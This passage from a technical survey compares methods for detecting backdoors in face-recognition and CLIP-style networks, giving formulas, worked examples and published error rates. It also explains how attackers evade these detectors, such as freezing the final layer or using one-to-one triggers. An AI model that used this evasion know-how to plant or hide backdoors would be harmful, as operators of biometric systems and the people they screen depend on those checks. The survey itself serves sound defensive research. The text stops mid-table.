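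The backdoors in Xu and colleagues' reference networks are all-to-one. A one-to-one backdoor among 10,575 identities could use any of about 112 million ordered pairs of impostor and victim, so the reference networks could include only a tiny fraction of them. The meta-classifier would have to recognise a trace common to one-to-one backdoors, and Xu and colleagues did not test whether such a trace exists.

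Open-set recognition raises a further problem because the networks output embeddings, while the meta-classifier receives a probability for each class. Class 3 means the same thing in every network, but the 40th number in one network's embedding need not correspond to the 40th in another's. A tester could replace the embeddings with the distances between them, which are comparable across networks. Ten queries would give 45 distances. This would be a new method, and the published results do not show how well it would work.

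### Reading only the final layer

DFBScanner, the one-millisecond test by Yu and colleagues, examines only the final classification layer. This layer has a weight vector wᵢ and a number bᵢ, called the bias, for each class i. It turns the features f(x) that the rest of the network has extracted from an image into a score for each class:

zᵢ = wᵢ · f(x) + bᵢ

During training, every poisoned image x̂ pushes up the score of the target class t. The standard training rule uses the gradient

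∂L/∂wₜ = (p(t) − 1) f(x̂)

where L is the training error and p(t) is the probability that the network currently gives to the target class. At first p(t) is close to 0, so the gradient is roughly −f(x̂). Training moves against the gradient and thus adds a multiple of f(x̂) to wₜ. The bias bₜ rises for the same reason. These repeated changes can make the target class's weights differ from those of the other classes.

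A backdoor changes the target class's parameters in different ways, depending on the network design and the trigger. In some networks the average weight rises, while in others the bias rises or only the shape of the weight distribution changes. DFBScanner, developed by Yu and colleagues, therefore computes up to 62 indicators for each class, including the average weight, the length of the weight vector and its similarity to the vectors of other classes. It averages a selection of these indicators into one score per class. If the list of scores differs too much from the average list for clean networks, DFBScanner reports a backdoor and names the class with the highest score as the target.

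The method detected 97.17% of the backdoors in a test on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean image classifiers, and raised false alarms on 0.95% of the clean networks. On a larger set of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean networks, the detection rate was almost the same, but the false alarm rate rose to 4.19%.

DFBScanner, which Yu and colleagues call data-free because it needs no images, still depends on reference networks. They trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored networks to select its indicators and set its thresholds. They also tried a variant for a tester who has no such collection but has downloaded a batch of networks. This variant flags the outliers in the batch. In groups of 11 to 25 clean networks and up to three backdoored ones, it found nearly all the backdoored networks. It cannot judge a single network on its own because it uses the clean majority of the batch as its reference.

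An attacker can avoid leaving traces in the final layer. Yu and colleagues trained a clean network, froze its final layer and then trained the rest on poisoned data. DFBScanner detected only 11.7% of these backdoors on CIFAR-10 and 2.5% on a set of traffic signs. But this method lowered the attack success rate by 8 to 9 percentage points and normal accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

### When the classification layer is missing

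DFBScanner examines the classification layer, which an open-set network lacks. The tester cannot simply substitute the embedding layer, because each of its rows corresponds to an entry of the embedding, not to a person. A backdoor that moves the impostor's embedding towards the victim's may change many of these entries slightly.

A tester could ask the supplier for the discarded layer. DFBScanner could then compute its indicators, but there is little reason to expect the same accuracy as in its published tests. Yu and colleagues tested it on classifiers with at most 200 classes, none of which recognised faces, and on backdoors that respond to the trigger on images of any class. A dishonest supplier could also train a new layer on clean images, so that it contains no trace of the backdoor, and leave the backdoor in the rest of the network. The supplier could do this without changing the deployed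 system, which does not use that layer.

Rebuilding the classification layer would not help the tester either. If they trained a new one on clean face images while keeping the suspect network's other weights fixed, the training would not include the poisoned images that distort the target class's weights. The new layer would be much like the frozen one that defeated DFBScanner.

Yu and colleagues suggest inspecting earlier layers if an attacker has frozen the final one. In an open-set network, only those earlier layers are available. Unnervik's second experiment examined two of them in face-recognition networks, and inspecting the better one gave an AUC of 0.78.

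## Offline tests that try to reconstruct the trigger

A tester can also search the suspect network for the trigger itself, without using reference networks. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced this approach for closed-set classifiers. Making a clean network classify every face as one particular person takes a large change to the images. If the network has an all-to-one backdoor and that person is the victim, adding the trigger is enough, and attackers usually keep triggers small to avoid notice. The tester therefore measures how large a change each identity requires and checks whether one requires far less than the rest.

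### How Neural Cleanse works

The tester needs white-box access and a set of clean images. For each identity t, Neural Cleanse searches for the mask m and the pattern p that minimise

Σₓ ℓ(t, f((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p)) + λ ‖m‖₁

The sum runs over the clean images x, and the network f receives each image with the candidate trigger added. The loss ℓ is small when the network classifies the triggered image as t. The mask size, ‖m‖₁, is the sum of the mask's values, so it measures how much of the image the trigger covers. The factor λ balances the loss against the mask size.

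The search uses gradient descent, as training usually does, but it adjusts the mask and the pattern while keeping the network's weights fixed. It also adjusts λ so that the network still classifies more than 99% of the triggered images as t. The search produces a mask size sₜ for each identity.

To find an unusually small mask, Wang and colleagues use the median absolute deviation (MAD). They take the median of all the mask sizes, calculate how far each size is from it, and take the median of those distances. A few extreme values hardly affect the result. The anomaly index of identity t is

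index(t) = |sₜ − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the denominator equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. If an identity has an index above 2 and a mask smaller than the median, Neural Cleanse reports a backdoor with that identity as the victim.

The following example uses invented mask sizes for a network with seven identities.

| Identity | A | B | C | D | E | F | G |
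|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask size (invented) | 20 | 60 | 75 | 90 | 100 | 110 | 120 |
| Distance from the median | 70 | 30 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Anomaly index | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The median is 90 and the MAD is 20, so the denominator is about 29.7. Only A's index exceeds the cutoff. If the attacker had used a larger trigger and A's mask had measured 40, A's index would have been 1.7 and the network would have passed the test.

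Wang and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse missed white-square triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels on a traffic-sign network with 32-by-32 images. On a face network, it still detected triggers that covered 39% of the image. They explain that a network with more classes normally needs larger masks, so a trigger can be larger and still stand out.

### Results on face networks

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on four backdoored face networks. They backdoored two by data poisoning and got the other two from the researchers who developed the trojan attack, in which the attacker computes the trigger.

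| Face network | Identities | Trigger | Attack success rate | Other identities flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | white square, about 1% of the image | 97.2% | 23 |
| PubFig | 65 | white square, about 1% of the image | 97.0% | 0 |
| VGG-Face, Trojan Square | 2,622 | computed square, 7% of the image | 99.9% | 1 |
| VGG-Face, Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | computed text and symbol, 7% of the image | 97.6% | 0 |

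Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor in all four networks. The anomaly index was above 3 for each of them and below 2 for their clean counterparts. There were only three clean counterparts, because two of the backdoored networks shared one. With so few networks, the true miss rate could be as high as 53% and the true false alarm rate as high as 63%, each at the 95% confidence level.

On YouTube Face, the test flagged 23 people besides the victim. Wang and colleagues do not consider this a problem, because these people were easier to attack than the rest, but it still leaves the operator with 24 possible victims.

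The cutoff of 2 is also hard to interpret with so many identities. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of them, or 29 of the 1,283 identities in a clean network, would be far enough below the median to be flagged. The clean YouTube Face network had no flagged identities, so its mask sizes evidently were not normally distributed. The cutoff worked here, but the usual statistical justification does not show how often it would fail on other face networks.

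The reconstructed triggers worked at least as well as the attackers' originals but did not always look like them. On YouTube Face, the reconstructed trigger was in the same place as the original square and had a mask size of 22.8, compared with 25 for the original. On Trojan Square, it was in a different place and had a mask size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original. A network can respond to patterns the attacker never chose, and finding any of them may be enough to detect the backdoor.

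An operator can use the reconstructed trigger to repair the network. Wang and colleagues added it to a fifth of a set of training images, kept the correct labels and trained the network on the set for one more pass. The attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 6.7% on YouTube Face and from 99.9% to 3.7% on Trojan Square. Training on clean images alone reduced the rate to 10.9% on Trojan Square but left it at 95.1% on YouTube Face.

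### Searching without clean images or in feature space

DeepInspect does not need clean images. Chen, Fu and colleagues, in *DeepInspect*, replace them with images that they recover from the network itself:

1. For each identity, start with an arbitrary image and adjust it until the network assigns a high probability to that identity. They recover five images per identity in this way.
2. Train a second neural network, the generator, to produce triggers. It receives random numbers and an identity t, and returns a pattern that makes the suspect network classify the recovered images as t. Training penalises patterns above a chosen size and aims for a success rate of at least 95%.
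3. Compare the sizes of the patterns for all identities. The outlier test is similar to the one in Neural Cleanse, with the same cutoff of 2, but it estimates the spread only from sizes below the median.

DeepInspect's generator covers all identities at once, whereas Neural Cleanse starts a new search for each. This made DeepInspect 9.7 times as fast on VGG-Face, which has 2,622 identities, although it was slower on a network that recognizes ten handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues tested the same two kinds of trojan attack on VGG-Face and obtained average indices of 6.91 and 6.68, while the clean networks stayed below 2.

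They also report that DeepInspect found some backdoors in traffic-sign and digit networks that Neural Cleanse missed, but both methods used the recovered images in that comparison. When clean images were available, the two performed about equally well. A tester can usually obtain ordinary face photographs, so the gain in speed probably matters more for face recognition than the ability to work without clean images.

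FeatureRE searches for triggers in feature space (the network's internal activations) instead of in the pixels. This is useful for triggers such as a colour filter, which changes nearly every pixel and so does not correspond to a small mask, but may still change the activations in a distinctive way. Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLIP-Inspector* that feature-space methods assume the image's embedding fully determines the classification. That assumption fits open-set face recognition, although Unnervik's table lists no evaluation of FeatureRE on that task.

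### Searching for glasses and hats

In *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks*, Raj, Pal and Arora (2025) look for an accessory that activates the backdoor, because a pattern of scattered pixels may prove that a network has a weakness but cannot be worn. They collected pictures of 50 items from the internet, including sunglasses, hats, fake moustaches, masks and bow ties. Their method first reconstructs a pattern much as Neural Cleanse does, with an extra penalty for edges. It then places each accessory where it most resembles that pattern, adds it to clean face images and measures how often the network classifies the altered images as the victim.

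The test used 50 closed-set face networks, each trained with a different accessory as the trigger, and the search was given the victim's identity. In 92% of the networks, the best accessory from the search's collection, which contained no exact copies of the triggers, worked on more than 80% of faces. An accessory of the right type and colour was among the top five in 74% of cases, compared with 56% for trying every accessory in many positions and sizes.

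An inexact copy of the trigger can still activate a backdoor, because backdoors often respond to objects similar to the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports that networks with sunglasses as the trigger also responded to 26 other accessories, in 20% of cases on average.

Detection was less successful. Raj and colleagues ran the search for every identity in ten clean and ten backdoored networks and called a network backdoored if any accessory worked on more than 80% of faces. This rule flagged 94% of the backdoored networks, presumably averaged over several runs, but also half of the clean ones. The AUC was 0.817, with a sampling error of about 0.10.

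### Natural backdoors

Raj and colleagues interpret the false alarms as a sign that their method finds inadvertent backdoors. Other researchers use the term "natural backdoor" for a pattern that reliably shifts the output of a network nobody has tampered with. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) compares these patterns to ordinary software vulnerabilities, which usually result from mistakes rather than sabotage, and hypothesizes that natural backdoors are widespread.

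Some experimental evidence from outside face recognition supports this. *What Do Deep Nets Learn?* (2021) describes a search that recovered small patterns, one for each class, from image classifiers trained on clean data. Adding such a pattern to other images was enough to attack the clean network. A natural backdoor of this kind gives a small mask, just as a planted one does. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls such weaknesses a primary concern and suggests that they may explain part of the false alarm rate of backdoor detectors.

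Jindal and colleagues mention the related problem that the search can end at a universal adversarial pattern, a single pattern that makes a network misclassify most images. The boundary between such a pattern and a natural backdoor is unclear, because optimisation can find either one in a clean network.

Whether such a result counts as a false alarm depends on the purpose of the test. It is a false alarm if the operator wants to know whether the supplier tampered with the network, but it is a real weakness if the operator wants to know whether a stranger could pass as somebody else. A clean network that mistakes most people wearing a certain hat for the same person is unsuitable for a border gate. But a supplier who did plant a backdoor can claim that it arose naturally, and finding a small mask is not enough to disprove this.

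*What Do Deep Nets Learn?* suggests a way to distinguish planted triggers from patterns that occur without tampering. Patterns recovered from a clean network also worked on a backdoored one, but the pattern recovered from the backdoored network did not work on the clean one. A tester could therefore try a suspicious pattern on a clean network trained for the same task. If the pattern works only on the suspect network, tampering is the more likely explanation. This check needs a clean reference network, which searching for the trigger alone does not. The experiment used a standard set of small photographs, so the difference may not be as clear for faces.

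### The cost of finding a one-to-one backdoor

The searches above all look for a trigger that works on everybody. The trigger of a one-to-one backdoor works for only one person, so it does little to shrink the mask needed to turn everyone else into the victim. Li and colleagues note that a backdoor limited to one class of input can evade detectors for this reason.

Wang and colleagues suggest a separate search for each pair of source and target, using only images of the source. They planted a backdoor for one such pair in a network for handwritten digits, and the modified search found it. Ten digits give only 90 ordered pairs, while the 10,575 identities in CASIA-WebFace give about 112 million. The table assumes that each search takes one minute.

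| Type of backdoor | Number of searches | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | 10,575 | about a week |
| One-to-one | 111,820,050 | about 213 years |

A thousand processors in parallel would reduce the 213 years to about 78 days. The time per search varies widely. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per identity on YouTube Face, whose images measure only 55 by 47 pixels, and at that speed all the pairs would take about 52 years. On the larger VGG-Face networks, Wang and colleagues put the full search at up to 17 days, or more than nine minutes per identity, which would mean almost 2,000 years for all the pairs.

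Wang and colleagues reduced the time on YouTube Face by 75% by stopping all searches early and completing only the most suspicious ones, along with a random sample for comparison. A 75% cut would still leave about 53 of the 213 years. They also write that a divide-and-conquer algorithm could reduce the computation for checking pairs from N times that of the original method to about log N times, but they did not test this. With 10,575 identities, checking pairs this way would take roughly 14 weeks at a minute per search. If the algorithm examined possible impostors in groups, it would have to detect a trigger that works on one person among thousands.

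Besides taking computing time, testing so many pairs could produce many false alarms. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.5 million harmless pairs would exceed the cutoff of 2. To expect no more than one false alarm, the tester would have to raise the cutoff to about 5.6, but the all-to-one backdoor in YouTube Face reached an index of only 3.9. The tester also needs photographs of every possible impostor, and the attacker may have chosen someone whose photographs are not in any public dataset.

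### When there is no list of identities

Neural Cleanse needs a target identity t. DeepInspect also needs one, both to recover images and to generate triggers. Open-set networks, which include most deployed systems, output embeddings and do not provide a target identity. *DiffMI* (2025) lists Microsoft Azure, Amazon Rekognition and Google Cloud Vision among the commercial platforms that rely on embeddings.

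A tester could use the stored embedding of each enrolled person as a target and search for a trigger that moves every face close to it. This would change the method, so the results for closed-set networks might not carry over. Searching a database of a million people would take almost two years at one minute per person, and every new enrolment would require another search. At a gate that compares travellers with their passports, the possible victims include everyone who holds a passport. The search would also miss the insider attack that Le Roux and colleagues tested if the tester ran it before the insider enrolled with the trigger.

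A tester can also build a classifier on top of the network and run Neural Cleanse on it. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this outside face recognition in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*. They planted a backdoor in an encoder, a network that turns images into embeddings, and trained three classifiers on its output. The attack's target was a picture of the digit one. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor through the digit classifier, with an index of 2.18, but not through the other two, which had no class for the digit one and gave indices of 1.23 and 1.49. For a face network, the tester would presumably have to include the victim among the classifier's identities without knowing who the victim is.

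### Searching for a trigger without a target

Feng and colleagues therefore developed DECREE, a search that needs no target because an all-to-one backdoor sends all triggered images to nearly the same place in the embedding space, wherever that is. They measured this effect on 1,024 small photographs of various objects. Adding the trigger raised the average cosine similarity between the embeddings from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored encoder, but only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one.

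DECREE looks for the smallest trigger with this effect. In the notation used above, it solves

minimise ‖m‖₁ subject to average similarity of E(x′ᵢ) and E(x′ⱼ) > 0.99

where E is the encoder and x′ᵢ and x′ⱼ are any two images with the candidate trigger added. DECREE then divides the mask size by the largest value possible for images of that format and reports a backdoor if the result is below 0.1. It runs one search per encoder, which took 15 to 20 seconds in their timing test.

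Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 333 backdoored and 111 clean encoders. It detected 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. It also worked with images from a dataset other than the one used in training. An attacker who knew the method raised the mask size to 0.14, above the threshold, but the attack success rate in one application fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. DECREE sometimes failed on triggers spread across the whole image and on attacks designed to be inconspicuous.

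None of the 444 encoders was a face-recognition network, and a search of the preprint literature found no test of DECREE or its successors on faces. The method might work on an all-to-one backdoor in such a network, because Le Roux and colleagues found that their backdoors gathered triggered faces in one region of the embedding space, the pattern DECREE tests for. But the required similarity of 0.99 may be too strict. In the example with Bruce Lee and Rowan Atkinson, the system accepts a match at a distance of 0.25, or a similarity of 0.75, so triggered faces could match one another without being as close together as DECREE requires. A tester would also have to measure the usual mask size for clean face networks before choosing a threshold.

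DECREE still cannot detect one-to-one backdoors, because the trigger has no common effect across many people. Restricting the search to images of one person does not help, because a good face-recognition network already gives those images similar embeddings, and a very small mask is enough to bring them closer together.

Later work has extended these searches, mainly for CLIP, a network that produces comparable embeddings for images and captions. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) reports that the triggers DECREE reconstructed were about ten times smaller on backdoored CLIP encoders than on a clean one. Some of the attacks used triggers spread over the whole image, so DECREE can find at least some triggers of this kind. The comparison used a clean encoder of the same architecture, which someone testing a downloaded face network may not have.

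Jindal and colleagues look for backdoors in a small network that a service provider adds to CLIP while leaving its encoders unchanged. Their search lets every pixel change by at most 4 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale, instead of penalising the size of a mask. The search classified 47 of 50 networks correctly and reached an AUC of 0.973, compared with 0.495 for an adapted version of Neural Cleanse. This helps with faint triggers, but the search still needs a list of candidate classes, so it does not solve the open-set problem.

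Two other defences for encoders, *BackdoorIDS* (2026) and *DEFUSE* (2026), do not need such a list, but they are runtime detectors because they return a verdict on each image the encoder receives.

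## Runtime detectors that watch a single network

The runtime detectors in this section each monitor a single face-recognition network and look for something unusual in the image or in the network's response to it. Some check whether the output stays the same when the image changes, some look for a small part of the image that determines the result, and others look for unusual activations inside the network.

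Researchers designed most of these detectors for closed-set classifiers with all-to-one backdoors, so for each method we need to ask whether it works on embeddings and whether it still works if the trigger affects only one person.

### Predictions that stay too steady

In an all-to-one backdoor, the trigger outweighs the rest of the image. If a second face is laid over the first, like a double exposure, a clean network becomes unsure whom it is looking at. A backdoored network still detects the trigger and still names the victim. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) built a detector for closed-set classifiers on this difference and called it STRIP:

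1. Blend the incoming image with N clean images, one at a time.
2. Run the network on each blended image and record the probability yᵢ that it gives to each identity i.
3. Calculate the entropy of each set of probabilities, which measures how unsure the network is.
4. Average the N entropies and flag the image if the result is below a threshold.

For blended image n, the entropy is

Hₙ = −Σᵢ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

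and the score of the incoming image is the average, H = (1/N) Σₙ Hₙ. The entropy is 0 if the network gives one identity a probability of 1. It is highest when all identities are equally probable, which for 10,575 identities gives about 13.4.

The operator needs only clean images to set the threshold. The operator calculates H for many of them, finds the mean and standard deviation, and chooses an acceptable false alarm rate. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 1% of clean images score more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. For a 1% false alarm rate, with a mean of 1.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the threshold would be 1.50 − 2.33 × 0.25 = 0.92.

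The following example uses invented probabilities for a network with four identities and an all-to-one backdoor whose victim is A. The person in front of the camera is B, and the detector makes three blends.

| Blend | B without the trigger: A, B, C, D | Entropy | B with the trigger: A, B, C, D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.85 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 |
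| 2 | 0.20, 0.10, 0.60, 0.10 | 1.57 | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.10, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.36 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Average | | 1.59 | | 0.30 |

The image without the trigger scores 1.59 and passes. The image with the trigger scores 0.30, well below 0.92, and STRIP flags it.

Gao and colleagues tested STRIP on handwritten digits, the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, but not on faces. With the false alarm rate set to 1%, STRIP missed fewer than 1% of triggered images overall. *From Detection to Correction* nevertheless lists STRIP as suitable for face recognition, but notes that it reduces accuracy on clean images by about 2% and has difficulty with natural-looking triggers.

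A one-to-one backdoor is harder for STRIP to detect because the network has to recognise both the trigger and the impostor, and blending in another person's face disturbs the impostor's features. If the backdoor survives only the first blend in the example, and the other two give the ordinary entropies of 1.57 and 1.36, the average is 1.06, which is above the threshold, so the impostor passes. Blending more gently would keep the backdoor active, but it would also lower the entropy of a clean network's predictions, making the two cases harder to tell apart.

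An open-set network gives no probabilities, so there is no entropy to calculate. The detector could instead measure how close the blended images' embeddings are to one another, or count how many blends still match the stored image. Either version would need a new threshold, and the error rates for classifiers would not apply. Blending may also be a poor way to disturb aligned faces, because a blend of two faces can look like a third person who resembles both.

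*FIDA* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) mentions STRIP-CL, an adaptation of STRIP for networks trained by contrastive learning, which learns embeddings from unlabelled images. PatchProcessing, another relative of STRIP, removes or shuffles pieces of the image and checks whether the predicted class changes, so it still needs a classifier on top of the embeddings.

### A small region that decides the result

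SentiNet, which Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino presented in its final form in 2020, starts from the idea that a trigger is small and works wherever it appears. It cuts out the part of the image that mattered most and tests it on other images:

1. Use the network's gradients to find the region that contributed most to the predicted identity.
2. Paste this region onto a set of clean images and count how many of them the network now assigns to that identity.
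3. Paste a meaningless pattern over the same area of the clean images and record how confident the network remains.
4. Flag the image if its region changes many predictions while the meaningless pattern leaves the network confident.

A large region can change predictions merely by covering the other person's face, so the third step tests a meaningless pattern of the same size and shape. If that pattern changes few predictions, the content of the original region must be responsible. The operator uses clean images to set the boundary between normal and suspicious results, as in STRIP.

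Chou and colleagues tested SentiNet on three kinds of attack, including the trojan attack on a face-recognition network, which uses a computed patch as its trigger. They report that SentiNet detected this attack well. The method is best suited to this type of backdoor because the patch is compact and works on everybody.

The second step fails with a one-to-one backdoor. If SentiNet cuts the checkerboard out of Bruce Lee's image and pastes it onto a hundred other faces, the network identifies none of them as Rowan Atkinson, so the checkerboard looks harmless. SentiNet also struggles with diffuse triggers, which have no small region to cut out. It can raise false alarms too, because the area around the eyes is so distinctive that pasting it onto other faces might change their predicted identity even in a clean network.

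A detector can avoid the first of these problems by removing the region from the original image instead of transplanting it. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP*, do this for CLIP, which embeds both images and captions. Their method, CLIPGuard, needs only black-box access. It divides the image into a grid, masks one cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. Where it moves most, a segmentation program outlines the objects or patches in the image. CLIPGuard then removes each outlined region s, fills the gap with plausible background and calculates

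score(s) = α ‖E(x̂ₛ) − E(x)‖ + β ΔSimₛ

Here E is the encoder, x the original image and x̂ₛ the image without the region. ΔSimₛ is the average drop in similarity between the image and the captions that fitted it best before the removal. The constants α and β weight the two parts. If the score exceeds a threshold, CLIPGuard treats the region as a trigger and passes on the repaired image. It also stores the region's embedding so it can recognise the same trigger more quickly next time.

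For face recognition, the detector could measure similarity to the matched person's stored embedding instead of similarity to captions. In principle, this would work against a one-to-one backdoor, because the impostor's own face stays in the image. In the earlier example, removing the checkerboard from Lee's cheek should raise his distance to Atkinson from 0.19 to about 1.32. Choosing the threshold would be harder, because hiding an honest traveller's eyes also moves the embedding.

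Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested CLIPGuard on images of ordinary objects, not faces. They planted backdoors in CLIP by poisoning 10% of the training images and tried seven types of trigger, including patches, faint patterns and printed words. CLIPGuard reduced the attack success rate to 1.05% at best, and its highest accuracy on clean images was 86.34%. Both figures are for repaired images, so they do not show how often the detector itself raises false alarms.

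### Unusual activations inside the network

A trigger may also leave signs in the layers between image and output. NIC, developed by Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), learns what normally happens in those layers and flags images that depart from it. It needs white-box access and a set of clean images:

1. Run the network on the clean images and record the activations in each layer.
2. For each layer, fit a boundary that encloses nearly all of these activations.
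3. Train a small classifier on each layer that predicts the final class from that layer's activations alone.
4. For each pair of neighbouring layers, learn which combinations of predictions normally occur together.
5. Flag a new image if its activations fall outside the boundaries or its predictions change from one layer to the next in an unusual way.

The fourth step is for cases like Lee with the checkerboard. The classifiers on the earlier layers might still identify the face as Lee, while those on the later layers identify it as Atkinson. Such an abrupt change from one clear identity to another should be rare in clean images.

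Ma and colleagues designed NIC mainly for adversarial examples, which, like backdoors, push a network from the right answer to a wrong one. They report over 90% accuracy on eleven kinds of attack, mostly on general image classifiers. NIC examines the impostor's image just as the camera delivers it, so a one-to-one backdoor does not defeat it the way it defeats SentiNet, which has to transfer the trigger to another person's image.

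NIC would be harder to adapt to an open-set network because its small classifiers need a fixed list of identities, and the people at a border gate are on no such list. Without these classifiers, NIC can only compare activations with the boundaries from the second step. This is like the weight-anomaly test described earlier, but with activations in place of weights, and it has a similar weakness. Activations can also fall outside the boundaries when an image has something the clean images lacked, such as a new camera or unusual lighting.

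### Following the embedding as the image disappears

*BackdoorIDS*, published in March 2026, works directly on embeddings. It covers the image piece by piece and tracks how the embedding changes. A clean image's embedding should drift gradually as more of the image is covered. A triggered image's embedding should hardly move while the trigger is active, jump when too little of the trigger is left, and then drift as a clean image's would.

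BackdoorIDS looks for this jump in five steps:

1. Divide the image into 256 patches, 16 across and 16 down.
2. Mask the patches one after another in random order and compute an embedding after each step. Stop when three quarters are masked, because beyond that point clean images also change abruptly.
3. Calculate the average cosine distance between the first five embeddings.
4. Multiply this distance by a factor s to obtain a radius.
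5. Group all the embeddings with a standard algorithm, DBSCAN, which links points that lie within the radius of one another in sufficiently dense areas. Accept the image if they form one group, and flag it otherwise.

The radius adapts to each image. In an example with invented distances, the first five embeddings of a clean image lie 0.010 apart on average and s is 5, so the radius is 0.050. Later embeddings that follow in steps of about 0.02 all join one group. In a triggered image, the first five might lie only 0.002 apart because the trigger fixes the result. The radius is then 0.010, and a jump of 0.4 when the trigger fails splits the embeddings into two groups. If the trigger fits into a single patch, the chance of masking it within the first five steps is only about 2%.

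The detector is one of the least demanding methods in this section because it needs no clean images, training or knowledge of the attack. However, the user must choose s. The researchers used 5 for small networks and 50 for two larger ones, CLIP and LLaVA-1.5 (which describes images in words).

They tested five combinations of network and attack, with triggers in 5% of the test images:

- BadEncoder and Drupe, two attacks on small encoders for house numbers and traffic signs, with a white square covering about a tenth of the image
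- BadCLIP on two versions of CLIP, one built as a convolutional network (ResNet-50) and one as a vision transformer, with an optimised patch covering about 2% of the image
- BadVision on LLaVA-1.5, with an optimised faint pattern across the whole image.

The table compares BackdoorIDS with PatchProcessing and with DeDe, which trains a decoder to reconstruct images from their embeddings and flags the ones it reconstructs badly. Each cell gives the miss rate followed by the false alarm rate.

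| Attack | BackdoorIDS | PatchProcessing | DeDe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 4.2% / 17.4% | 15.7% / 22.7% | 11.0% / 18.5% |
| Drupe | 17.3% / 19.2% | 25.3% / 25.1% | 30.1% / 20.9% |
| BadCLIP, convolutional | 6.9% / 28.4% | 36.9% / 31.8% | 29.8% / 25.3% |
| BadCLIP, transformer | 4.2% / 25.8% | 17.0% / 26.8% | 44.9% / 28.0% |
| BadVision | 3.0% / 23.8% | 59.0% / 27.5% | 93.0% / 29.7% |

BackdoorIDS had the lowest miss rate in every row. Its miss rate was higher for Drupe than for the other attacks, but the backdoor worked on only about half of the images it missed, compared with 89.5% of those it flagged. The backdoor both escaped detection and worked on 7.59% of Drupe's triggered images.

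The false alarm rates, between 17.4% and 28.4%, are far too high for a border gate. With 10,000 honest travellers a day, they would produce about 1,700 to 2,800 false alarms. Larger patches, 8 across and 8 down, lowered the false alarm rate on the transformer version of CLIP from 25.8% to 6.7%, which would still mean almost 700 false alarms a day, but raised the miss rate from 4.2% to 13.6%. Increasing s has a similar effect, and the researchers found that the false alarm rate drops sharply at first while detection declines only a little.

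Detection also depends on image quality. On the transformer version of CLIP, it failed once JPEG quality fell below 40 out of 100. The small encoders were less sensitive to compression. An operator would therefore have to test the detector on images from the actual camera, after whatever compression the system applies.

The method is slower than a single recognition because it processes up to 192 masked images for each original, though a graphics processor can handle many of them in parallel. On a fast consumer card, it took about 0.03 seconds per image for the small encoders, 0.2 seconds for CLIP and 3.2 seconds for LLaVA-1.5. A face-recognition network would probably be closer to the first two, so the method is probably fast enough to use at a gate.

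None of these tests involved faces or one-to-one backdoors. The researchers explain the jump by saying that the network's output depends almost only on the trigger. This cannot be entirely true of a one-to-one backdoor, since the network also has to recognise the impostor. Masking the impostor's eyes or mouth could move the embedding early, which would widen the radius and make the later jump less conspicuous. The jump might still be large enough to notice, because the embedding has to leave the victim's region at some point. Clean faces could also cause false alarms if their embeddings change abruptly when a key feature is masked.

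### Adding noise to faces

SymND, by Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2025), is designed for faces. It protects networks that learn general facial embeddings from unlabelled images. Other programs then use these embeddings for tasks such as estimating age or expression. In *FIDA*, Chen and colleagues describe SymND as a detector that adds symmetric noise to the input to expose a trigger at runtime, but their survey gives no error rates for it.

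These detectors are based on reasoning similar to STRIP's. With many backdoors, after noise is added to the images, the embeddings of triggered images stay tightly grouped near the attacker's target, while those of clean images spread out more. The detector can compare the embeddings with one another, so it doesn't need a list of identities.

When the backdoor is one-to-one, noise has an advantage over blending because it leaves the impostor's face in place, so the backdoor can stay active during the test. But developers also train face-recognition networks to cope with poor images, so a good clean network may give nearly the same embedding with or without moderate noise. A stable embedding would then be weak evidence of a backdoor. SymND's intended use does not resolve this problem, because a network that estimates age or expression need not separate individuals as sharply as one at a border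 gate.

### Asking a vision-language model to find the trigger

A vision-language model takes an image and a question as input and answers in words. *From Detection to Correction*, published in August 2025, uses five commercial models of this kind to look for triggers in face images. The system, TrueBiometric, works as follows:

1. Send the image to all five models with the same prompt. It asks for anything unusual that could serve as a trigger, such as a sticker, unnatural make-up, a hidden watermark, or glasses or a hat that look digitally inserted.
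2. Read each answer as "poisoned" or "clean". In the experiments, the researchers did this by hand.
3. Flag the image if at least three models call it poisoned.
4. Try to remove the trigger from flagged images by adding a calculated pattern of noise.

The researchers intend the system for both cleaning training data and checking images at runtime. They tested detection on 100 images each from PubFig and LFW, two collections of photographs of well-known people, and on 100 images of objects. The triggers in PubFig were digitally applied lipstick, eyeliner and blush, and those in LFW were patches.

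| Model | PubFig: missed, of 10 | PubFig: false alarms, of 90 | LFW: missed, of 17 | LFW: false alarms, of 83 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 17 |
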